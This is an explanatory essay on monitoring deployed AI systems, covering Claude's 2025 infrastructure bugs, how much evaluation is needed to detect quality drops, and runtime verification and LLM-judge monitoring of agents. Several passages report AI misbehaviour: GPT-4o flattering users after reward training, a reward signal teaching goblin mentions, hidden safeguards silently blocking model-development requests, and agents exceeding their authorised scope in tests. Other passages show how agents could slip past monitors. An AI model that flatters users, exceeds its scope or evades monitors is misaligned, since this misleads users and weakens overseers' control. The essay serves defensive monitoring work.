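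Top-k, unlike the quality of an answer, has a complete specification: it must return the *k* largest numbers in a list. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (automated tests of single functions) and noted that Anthropic planned instead to rely even more on evaluations of the model. His criticism is reasonable, because the faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors, and engineers could have compared the TPU results with those. But a unit test could easily have missed the bug by running top-k alone and with the wrong batch size. An assertion in the live service could check, for a small sample of requests, whether the most probable token was still on the list. Even that might miss the bug, because adding the check changes which operations run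 next to the faulty one.

An ordinary monitoring rule could also have exposed the routing fault, if someone had thought of it beforehand. The length of a request is known before a model processes it, so counting the short requests that reached long-context servers would have shown the problem without anyone having to judge the answers.

### Why the tests and canaries missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also test the model themselves and deploy to small canary groups first. According to the postmortem, the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if the model makes a syntax error and corrects it after running the program, a benchmark that scores only the final answer may record a pass, even though the user had to wait longer.

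Each fault also had different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic serves Claude on TPUs, Nvidia's graphics processors and Amazon's Trainium chips, and also sells access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither service had the corrupted tokens. The reports Anthropic received looked like random variation with no common cause.

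Comparing error rates between a canary and the control doesn't help here, because a degraded answer from Claude still counts as a successful response. The company can't score most live answers automatically. It can run its own test questions on the canary, but the results are noisy.

Engineers also can't require both versions to give identical answers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the language model Llama 3.1 8B several times on about 25,000 benchmark questions, changing only things that should make no difference, such as the type or number of chips. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped between right and wrong. Rounding errors cause these flips even at temperature zero. The flips roughly cancelled out, so accuracy stayed about the same, but a rule requiring identical answers would have rejected every one of these harmless changes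 to the setup.

The load balancing change of August 29 shows another gap. It didn't alter any model, so engineers had little reason to test answer quality before making it. It made answers worse only because the routing fault was already there.

### How many tests would have been enough

Anthropic says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise can hide a small drop in the average pass rate. The postmortem doesn't give pass rates, but suppose that Claude passes 80% of a set of test questions when everything works and 60% on affected requests. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average pass rate falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points, from 80% to 79.84%.

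To compare two versions, engineers run *n* tests on each. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d*, the number they need is approximately:

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

Here *p* is the normal pass rate, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two error rates. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.0016, *n* is 7.85 × 0.32/0.00000256, or about 981,000. Because *d* is squared, a fault that affects 20 times as many requests needs only a 400th as many tests:

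| Where the tests run | Share of requests affected | Fall in pass rate | Tests needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All servers, early August | 0.8% | 0.16 points | 981,000 |
| All servers, worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | 2,450 |
| The faulty servers only | 100% | 20 points | 63 |

(Results also vary more at a 60% pass rate than at 80%. Allowing for this raises the last figure to 79 and the middle one to about 2,590.)

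A million tests is about 40 times the whole set that Kübler and colleagues used, and waiting for the results would take too long for most canary releases. Testing each server group separately reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of more than 10,000, because results from healthy servers no longer dilute those from faulty ones.

Testing each server group separately increases the number of false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, engineers can expect one false alarm, on average, every time they test all the groups. Lowering the rate to 0.25% for each group keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but raises the number of tests needed to about 150 per group. That is still only about 3,000 tests for all 20 groups, plus 150 on a healthy reference.

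The engineers also have to group the servers to isolate the fault. In this case, they would have had to send short questions to the long-context servers, which were not supposed to receive any, because a test suite of long documents might have passed. Grouping by server would have helped less with the compiler bug, which appeared and disappeared on the same machine depending on the batch size.

Another way to reduce the noise is to ask both versions the same questions and compare the results question by question. Kübler and colleagues recommend this because only the questions on which the two versions disagree provide evidence of a decline. If 2% of scores flip, detecting a drop of d (expressed as a fraction) takes 7.85 × 0.02/d² questions, so a drop of 0.16 percentage points takes about 61,000 questions instead of 981,000. They used this method to detect a drop of 0.3 points in a larger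 Llama model with about 20,000 questions.

The saving depends on how random the answers are. When Kübler and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.3, about 20% of scores flipped from one run to the next, and at that rate detecting a drop of 0.16 points would take 613,000 questions. Testing at temperature zero reduces the noise but could miss a fault in how the software chooses tokens at random. Engineers can also leave out questions whose scores never flip. On one benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 gave the same result in all ten noisy runs, so removing them cut the number of questions by nearly half.

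### User reports and privacy

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The first reports came in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish them from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only at the end of the month. Complaints alone are weak evidence of a decline. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a 2023 case in which users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" and OpenAI denied having made significant changes after release.

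Requests that get normal answers dilute the signal from complaints, just as they dilute test results. Suppose a degraded answer is five times as likely as a normal one to cause a complaint. If 0.8% of requests are affected, total complaints rise by about 3%, which nobody would notice, but if 16% are affected, they rise by 64%. This fits Anthropic's account, in which negative reports spiked on August 29, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the spike with that day's load balancing change because they had no clear way to link reports to recent changes.

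OpenAI built such a link two months later, when users complained about its programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and removed some older machines that had slight problems. A bug in token selection had caused some answers to switch language mid-sentence, as Claude's had. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

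The team found no single large cause, and it apparently missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by Fitch, a Codex user, describes a defect that OpenAI shipped on October 1, 2025. Programs that Codex started could run with different settings from the user's own, without obvious error messages. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026.

Privacy rules make such complaints harder to investigate. Anthropic restricts when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and this kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. A company under such rules depends on users to send examples, and users send only the errors they notice. They can easily spot a Thai word in an English answer, but a plausible wrong figure may go unreported. The company's own test questions raise no privacy problem, though they may not resemble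 what users ask.

Users can also misjudge the cause. In November 2026, some accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. According to the Ukrainian news report *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* (РБК-Україна), the entrepreneur Drew Breunig said that asking the model about its behaviour proves nothing, because it almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

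The suspicion had some basis, however. Anthropic denied the accusation, but *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian report, says the company admitted that hidden safeguards had been a mistake. For the first two days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, these safeguards applied, without warning, to requests about developing advanced language models. They affected about 0.03% of traffic. Users cannot easily tell a hidden restriction from a silent failure, and those who discover one have less reason to believe the next denial. Anthropic now shows a message when it blocks a request, and has asked users with unfinished tasks to send their session identifiers so it can investigate each case.

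### GPT-4o: a rollout that passed its A/B test

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The serving software worked as intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had rewarded the wrong behaviour and the tests before release had not measured it. Better statistics would not have prevented this failure.

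OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. But the test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to increase. Adding a million more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

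Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), so the company had only these impressions to weigh against good metrics. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it knew that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which reduced the harm within hours. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Anthropic took 30 days to start deploying a fix for its routing fault. OpenAI's problem was easier to spot because the change reached everyone who used the model and had one recognisable symptom. It was also simpler to roll back because the engineers knew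 which update to undo.

### What the companies changed, and what happened in 2026

By the time Anthropic published its postmortem, it had developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably and had added a test for unexpected characters before deployment. It said it would also run evaluations continuously on its production systems and build better tools for investigating user reports without giving up privacy. These changes address the dilution and the noise, at least for faults in the servers.

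In response, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned an early test phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates. Blocking a launch because of testers' impressions, despite good A/B results, will sometimes delay a good update, but it might have stopped this one.

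Seven months after its first postmortem, Anthropic had to publish another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three separate changes that together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. This time the faults were in Claude Code and related products, and the servers behind them were working normally:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, but users minded more than it expected, and it reversed the change on April 7.
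- On March 26, it released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

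The deletion bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, including when engineers tested the public version. Other software had also hidden the compiler bug. User reports again allowed the company to find the problems. Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response to weeks of complaints.

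Anthropic has since promised to gradually release any change that could reduce the quality of answers, with soak periods in which the change runs for some time before it reaches more users. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as customers. A soak period gives slow faults time to appear, such as a fault that occurs only after an hour of inactivity. It also allows more time to run the tests needed to detect a small drop in quality, though it doesn't reduce the number required.

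Rollback has a further limit when a fault gets into a model's training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault with a trivial symptom. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI found the source by splitting its traffic by personality, much as an operator might split tests by server group. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response roughly 80 times that of other traffic. A reward signal for that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

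OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. But the habit of mentioning goblins had already spread to answers without that personality, and the company found many examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, a later model whose training had begun before anyone identified the cause. Returning to an earlier version would not have removed those examples. OpenAI instead gave GPT-5.5 an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

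## Software agents: checking rules on each action

Anthropic needed statistics to detect that Claude's answers had got worse, because nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. Rules become useful again when a language model takes actions as well as giving answers. A software agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file reader, a web browser or an email account. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action.

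Each action an agent takes is a tool call with a name and arguments. For example, it might send an email by calling *send_email* with a recipient and a text. A courier firm can't specify the best reply to a restaurant, but it can specify that the agent must not email more than 50 customers an hour. Runtime verification needs rules like this one, so it suits an agent better than a bare model, which produces only text that a monitor has to interpret before it can apply a rule.

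### Recording an agent's trace

To check such rules, a monitor needs a trace that records every action in a consistent format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how services record their operation, is extending its formats to agents. Its basic record is a span, which covers one operation from start to end. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the main operations, such as *invoke_agent* for a run of an agent and *execute_tool* for a tool call. Each call to the model also has its own span, which covers either a response or a request for a tool call, according to *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. A trace can therefore show that the model requested an action but the program never carried it out, perhaps because a monitor blocked it.

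A span can also include the agent's name and version, the type of any error, and an identifier for the conversation. The identifier lets a monitor keep a separate state machine for each conversation, just as Shen and colleagues keep one for each file to avoid false alarms. But separating conversations can make the monitor miss violations that span several of them. An agent with long-term memory could read a confidential file in one conversation and send its contents in another, and neither conversation would break a rule on its own.

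Spans leave out instructions and messages unless operators opt in to recording them. This default protects users' privacy, but a monitor can't check rules about message content if the trace doesn't include the messages.

The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that they now have their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's site, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Greptime (2026), another vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.41 requires the name of each *execute_tool* span to include the tool's name.

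OpenTelemetry asks existing recording software not to switch versions by default, so two agents at the same firm may record the same fact under different names. A monitor that searches for the new name will find nothing in records that use the old one and will raise no alarm. The trace therefore needs its own schema check, like the one Google uses for model inputs.

Recording a trace doesn't stop an agent from acting. A program usually exports the span for an operation after the operation ends, so a monitor that reads spans detects an email only after the agent has sent it. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened from records, but some cases were discovered only days or months later, because a log doesn't trigger an alert unless something checks it while the agent is running.

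### A sequence that breaks a rule

Suppose the courier firm's agent answers emails from restaurants and can look up contracts. The firm sets a rule that after reading a confidential file, the agent may not send a message outside the firm without a person's approval. A state machine with four states can check this:

| State | Agent reads a confidential file | Person approves a message | Agent sends an outside message | Anything else |
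|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free (initial) | Restricted | Free | Free | Free |
| Restricted | Restricted | Approved | Broken | Restricted |
| Approved | Restricted | Approved | Restricted | Approved |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

An approval covers one message, and then the machine returns to Restricted. The approval also lapses if the agent reads another confidential file, because the agent might add the new information to the message.

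Now a restaurant asks what its deliveries will cost next year:

| Step | Tool call | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the restaurant's email | Free |
| 2 | Search the firm's files for "delivery prices" | Free |
| 3 | Read another restaurant's confidential contract | Restricted |
| 4 | Save a draft reply | Restricted |
| 5 | Email the reply to the restaurant | Broken |

Each step looks harmless on its own. Because the agent's job includes reading contracts and answering restaurants, a monitor that checked each call separately would either allow all five or stop the agent from doing its job. The order also matters, since the agent would not have broken the rule if it had sent its reply before opening the contract.

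A monitor that checks actions before they happen can stop the agent at step 5. Sending the email would lead to Broken, so the monitor holds the email and asks a person to approve it. If the person approves, the machine moves to Approved, the email goes out and the machine returns to Restricted.

The approval has to apply to one exact text, or the agent could get approval for one draft and send another. Programs that check a file's permissions before opening it have the same weakness.

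The rule also depends on correct labels. If nobody has marked the contract as confidential, the machine stays in Free and misses the violation.

### How AgentSpec applies a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing such rules and a program that enforces them. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The check is a list of true-or-false conditions, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The enforcement is the response. The firm's rule might look like this:

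```
rule @confirm_outside_message
trigger
    send_email
check
    confidential_file_read
    to_outside_address
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The response *user_inspection* pauses the agent and asks the user whether to continue. A rule can instead stop the task or carry out a prepared action, such as slowing a car. Another option is to send the model the rule it was about to break so that it can plan a different action. Each condition is a short program that receives the user's instruction and the trace so far, so *confidential_file_read* can search the earlier steps.

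In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. A rule requires the user to confirm a payment unless the recipient is a verified family member. This payment therefore goes through, but one to a new colleague who is also called Bob is held for confirmation. A user who wants to confirm every payment could delete the family-member condition.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used framework for agents. They intercept the function that runs each step of the agent's loop at three points: before an action, after the action produces a result, and when the agent finishes. The check runs outside the model, so the firm can switch models without rewriting its rules, as long as the tools stay the same.

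Checking rules takes little time. For an agent that writes code, evaluating the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds, and the agent ran for an average of 25.4 seconds. For one that controls a robot, the averages were 1.11 milliseconds and 9.82 seconds. A hundred checks in one run of the code agent would add about 1% to its running time. Acting on the result of a check can take much longer, especially if the agent has to wait for a person.

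### Test results for code, robots and cars

Wang and colleagues gave the code agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as installing untrusted software or copying sensitive files. The agent refused many of them and tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw, so there was nothing for the rules to flag. Leaving out those 58 attempts raises the share to 91%, which agrees with the paper's claim of over 90%. Of the remaining 31 misses, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks information indirectly, for example through its running time.

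Wang and colleagues then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. So 17% of the alarms were false, even though every instruction was supposed to be risky. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

The robot test did include safe tasks, and adding rules lowered the agent's success rate on them from 58.6% to 54.3%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it could otherwise do. With rules, the agent completed no dangerous tasks in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. One rule prevented 96 dangerous tasks by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. In one task, the robot fills a mug, finds a laptop and pours. The *pour* command doesn't specify the laptop, so the monitor has to get the target from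 an earlier step.

In the driving test, the rules prevented traffic violations in all eight scenarios. The rules and the scenarios came from the same earlier project, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears.

The code agent's results also point to a limit of the method. The robot's actions have specific names, such as *pour*, *throw* and *turn on*, but the code agent does nearly everything through one tool that runs Python programs. Nearly all its actions therefore have the same trigger, and the rules' conditions have to detect danger from the program's text. For instance, one rule checks for a web address outside an approved list together with a command that outputs the downloaded content. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that analysing how data moves through the program could make this check more accurate. An operator can make the triggers more specific by giving the agent several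 narrow tools, such as one that only reads files in a certain folder, but the agent will then be able to do less.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, but elsewhere it describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be recall.

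Some of the model's rules were too narrow and others too broad. A rule to protect configuration files recognised only the files named in its examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. A rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, even for watering plants. A person can spot these mistakes by reading the rules before they take effect, but finding similar mistakes in the weights of a neural network is much harder.

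### Checking text with RvLLM

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, apply runtime verification to what a model writes. An expert writes rules about a subject and describes each condition in ordinary language. A rule from Singapore's railway regulations, for example, becomes:

InRailway(x) ⇒ not ChewGum(x)

A language model called the perception agent reads the text and labels each condition as true, false or unknown for each person or object. RvLLM then puts the rules into a standard form and derives everything that follows from them. If RvLLM finds a condition both true and false, it reports an inconsistency. If it derives something new, it queries the original model about that result and compares the answers.

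Suppose a model outputs that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. The expert has supplied the rule that if x > y and z > 0, then xz > yz. With z = 10, it follows that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM prompts the model to judge whether this is true, and the model answers no. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, and RvLLM detects this without being able to compare the numbers itself.

In the railway test, Zhang and colleagues encoded 31 of the 53 regulations, which took a researcher three days, and checked 304 written scenarios. GPT-4.1 recognised 58% of the violations on its own and 81% with RvLLM. The gain for the 13 models tested ranged from 16 to 50 percentage points. But a scenario counted as a violation if either the model or RvLLM flagged it, so adding RvLLM could only increase the number of scenarios flagged, including lawful ones. The share of lawful scenarios cleared fell from 100%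 to 83% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only 24 of the 304 scenarios were lawful, so these false alarms would matter far more on a real railway, where most passengers keep the rules.

The perception agent is a learned component, so the monitor can misread the text it checks. Zhang and colleagues also tested RvLLM on school problems about inequalities, using rules for three common kinds of error. One small model got 23 of the 40 problems wrong. RvLLM caught 12 of those errors when DeepSeek-V3 was the perception agent but only 5 when a weaker model was. RvLLM is also much slower than AgentSpec, averaging 1.6 to 16 seconds per railway scenario. If a rule depends only on a tool's name and arguments, the monitor can read both directly from the call and needs no perception agent.

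### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only observe a program's steps and halt the program can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. One of his examples, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, is the courier firm's rule without the approvals.

The argument rests on what the monitor knows. It sees one run of the program, and only the part that has already happened. It therefore has to halt the program as soon as the steps so far break the rule, even if later steps might have put things right. It also has to detect any violation after a finite number of steps. Let G be the set of acceptable runs, and let σ[..i] be the first *i* steps of a run σ. G is a safety property if, for every run σ outside G, there is some *i* such that:

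σ[..i] followed by τ is outside G, whatever the continuation τ

Every bad run therefore has a step after which nothing can repair it. The monitor has to halt the program just before that step, which is step 5 in the contract example.

"The task gets done" is not a safety property, because no finite trace can show that the agent will never finish. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the customer has been served, but the seller can stop acting, and halting the seller won't provide the service either.

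Adding a deadline turns the requirement that an agent finish its task into a safety property, such as "the agent never takes more than 50 steps to finish". The monitor can enforce that by halting the agent, but the task remains unfinished. If the deadline is in seconds, the monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing, but it can raise an alarm when the deadline passes, as a watchdog timer does.

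Restricting what the agent may report is often more useful. For example, a rule could forbid the agent from declaring a programming task finished unless all tests have passed since it last changed the code. This is a safety property, and AgentSpec could check it with its trigger for the end of a task. The agent may still fail to complete the task under this rule.

A monitor also cannot check "the answer is helpful", though for a different reason. An operator could make this a safety property by treating every unhelpful answer as a bad event, but the monitor would need a precise test for unhelpfulness, which nobody can write.

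The courier firm can't directly enforce "the agent reveals nothing from the contract" either. An email reveals something if the agent would have written it differently had the contract been different, but the monitor observes only one run. The firm has to use a stricter rule that covers every outside message, so an agent that has read a contract needs approval even to tell a customer that a courier is running late.

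A monitor that can also hold back actions and release them later can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For instance, it could hold a payment until the goods arrive, so that no customer pays for goods that never come. It still couldn't make an agent finish a task that is too hard for the agent.

Even for safety properties, the guarantee holds only if the monitor can halt the agent, the agent can't alter the monitor, and the monitor sees every relevant action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent can pass on the contract's contents by uploading a file or posting a comment on a website, which a rule triggered only by *send_email* would miss.

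### Irreversible actions

If an operator can undo an agent's action, an alarm afterwards may be enough. When an agent damages a document, the operator can restore an earlier version, much as engineers roll back a faulty release. But the operator can't recall an email that a competitor has read, and may never recover a payment to a stranger. Checking such actions is useful only before the agent carries them out. Because AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, an operator can run them before every action and ask for a person's approval only when an action is irreversible.

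Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup. A firm can correct a wrong price on its website within a minute, but customers may already have ordered at that price.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another, the money is missing from both. One of the driving rules that o1 wrote made the car brake suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, whereas the rule written by people adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. An agent therefore needs a planned fallback, as the taxiing aircraft does. For some tasks, this means completing or reversing the current step before stopping.

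### A second model as judge

Many harmful actions break no rule that anyone anticipated. For example, an agent's email may insult a customer or promise a refund the firm never offers. Where no rule can be written, operators can have a second language model read each proposed action and judge whether it is harmful. Naveed and colleagues find that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mainly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims, so operators have little independent data on how accurate these models are in live use.

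Even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For a million actions, the results are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

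Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or 0.9%. In general, if *r* is the share of harmful actions, *c* the share of them that the judge catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

rc / (rc + f(1 − r))

Catching every harmful action would raise this share only to 1%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. At the original rate, a person reviewing the alarms would see about 111 harmless actions for each harmful one and might soon start approving actions out of habit. If the errors are independent, false alarms would also interrupt about 39% of tasks with 50 harmless actions.

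The usual reply is staged review. A cheap judge screens every action, a slower and more careful one examines only the alarms, and a person sees what is left. Suppose the second judge confirms 90% of the correct alarms and only 2% of the false ones. Rules can reduce the number of false alarms further by sending the judges only actions that could do serious harm, such as payments and outside messages. The table assumes that these make up a tenth of all actions and include all 100 harmful ones:

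| Review process | Alarms that reach a person | Harmful actions among them | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, all actions | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| One judge, selected actions | 1,089 | 90 | 8% |
| Two judges, all actions | 281 | 81 | 29% |
| Two judges, selected actions | 101 | 81 | 80% |

If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the person's work falls from 336 hours to about 3.5 hours. But the second judge wrongly dismisses nine harmful actions that the first had caught.

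These figures assume that the second judge rejects most of the first one's false alarms. If both are similar models, they may flag the same harmless actions. If the second judge confirmed half of the false alarms on all actions, about 5,000 of them would reach the person, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be right. A person or a model with additional information, such as the customer's order, is more likely to correct the first judge than another model reading the same text.

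Staged review also can't catch the ten harmful actions that the first judge missed. People could check a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm, but only about one in 99,000 is harmful, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. To estimate the judge's catch rate, the operator has to test the judge on actions already known to be harmful, without carrying them out. With 100 test cases and a true catch rate of 90%, the estimate has a standard error of three percentage points, but it covers only the kinds of harm that the operator thought to include.

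## What surveys of practice find and what regulators require

An operator who wants to buy a monitor, such as a language model that judges an agent's actions, will usually find no published test of how well it works in live use. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, which selected 94 sources from 7,186 search results, shows how rare such tests are. Of the 94 sources, 37 were academic publications and 57 were grey literature: 39 websites of monitoring tools, 16 preprints, a blog post and a technical report.

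Of these sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and the rest report on practice. Sorting the 78 by type of publication shows where the tests are missing:

| Evaluation | Academic | Grey literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

A third of the academic publications report a live test, but only one of the 54 grey sources does. This matters most for generative AI, where 46 of the 50 sources are grey literature. Some vendors instead publish adoption figures, such as Coralogix's claim that more than 4,000 teams use its platform, but a widely used monitor can still miss faults. Vendors may also have run tests they never published, so the table measures public evidence rather than how many monitors work.

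### Automatic detection, manual diagnosis

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: defining what to check, observing the system, detecting problems, notifying people, analysing the cause and responding. Engineers choose metrics and write schemas mostly by hand, with some software support for setting thresholds. Software then runs the checks and sends the alerts, and people read logs and compare groups of users to find out what went wrong.

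The review found only two main kinds of automatic response. Guardrails block or mask forbidden output, mostly in generative systems, and automatic retraining updates conventional models. Both usually follow a preset rule, whatever caused the fault. Retraining should improve a courier firm's estimates after a bridge closes, but if the weather feed is broken, the new model will learn from bad data.

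Finding the cause of a problem is the most commonly reported difficulty, appearing in 31 of the 94 sources, partly because most monitors cover only part of the system. No source covers all five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the output, and only eight cover four. An engineer who sees a change in the predictions may therefore have no record of what happened in the database or the app.

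Only two sources describe monitoring concept drift directly, although input drift is among the most commonly monitored properties. Many sources describe tracking accuracy, which can also reveal concept drift.

### How engineers tell a fault from a harmless change

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups about how engineers deal with these problems. The 37 participants came from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Most were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and they described real incidents step by step.

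Bad data was the dominant type of failure, as it was in many of Google's outages. Teams in six of the seven sessions watched the distribution of their models' predictions as a general warning sign. But changes in that distribution are hard to interpret because metrics "naturally go up or down", as one participant said.

Engineers look for other information to explain the change. In four sessions, they compared groups of customers. A national holiday may change sales in only one country, whereas a broken data source can affect every country at once. In one incident, all the groups had shifted, though in different ways, because of an outage in a system the model depended on.

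The team that had this incident responds to a shift only when several signals change together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. If each of these two signals raised a false alarm on 1% of days, and they were independent, both would do so on only one day in 10,000. But the rule also misses more real problems, such as the bridge closure, which changes neither the inputs nor the predictions.

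Some teams compare predictions with what they know about their customers. One team expects about 5% of cases to be positive, so it would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that the population or the model had changed. Teams also ask business analysts about alarms, because analysts know about sales campaigns and supply problems that could explain them. This often works, but each alarm takes up an analyst's time.

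Participants described five gaps in the information they have:

- **Boundaries between teams.** Data engineers often monitor the tables and machine learning engineers the model, so a fault can pass from one team's system to another's without an alarm.
- **Dependencies.** Most teams had no map of how data flows through the system. One spent about two weeks tracing a fault to a configuration change. Another had such a map and quickly found the filter that was removing its data.
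- **Recent changes.** Teams record versions of code and settings, but their tools don't connect these records to alarms. Anthropic had the same problem when it failed to link complaints about Claude to a load balancing change made that day.
- **Outcomes.** Some teams withhold the model's action from a small control group to see what would have happened without it. Others can't do this because of regulation or the risk of losses.
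- **Outside events.** Teams had no systematic record of events that affect their data. One described models that retrained on a passing event and then performed worse once it was over.

These accounts explain why diagnosis takes so long, but they come from a small group of volunteers, who may care more about monitoring than most engineers do. Leest and colleagues also did not check what participants told them against dashboards or incident records.

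### What practitioners told NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, heard similar complaints from a larger group. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, universities and industry, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort the results into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply them to the courier firm:

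| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Average error of the delivery estimates |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Time taken to return an estimate |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Whether customers understand the estimate |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | False orders meant to distort the estimates |
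| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Whether the firm keeps the required records |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people more widely? | Effects on couriers' safety |

Human factors accounted for a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so researchers may be neglecting a problem that practitioners often encounter.

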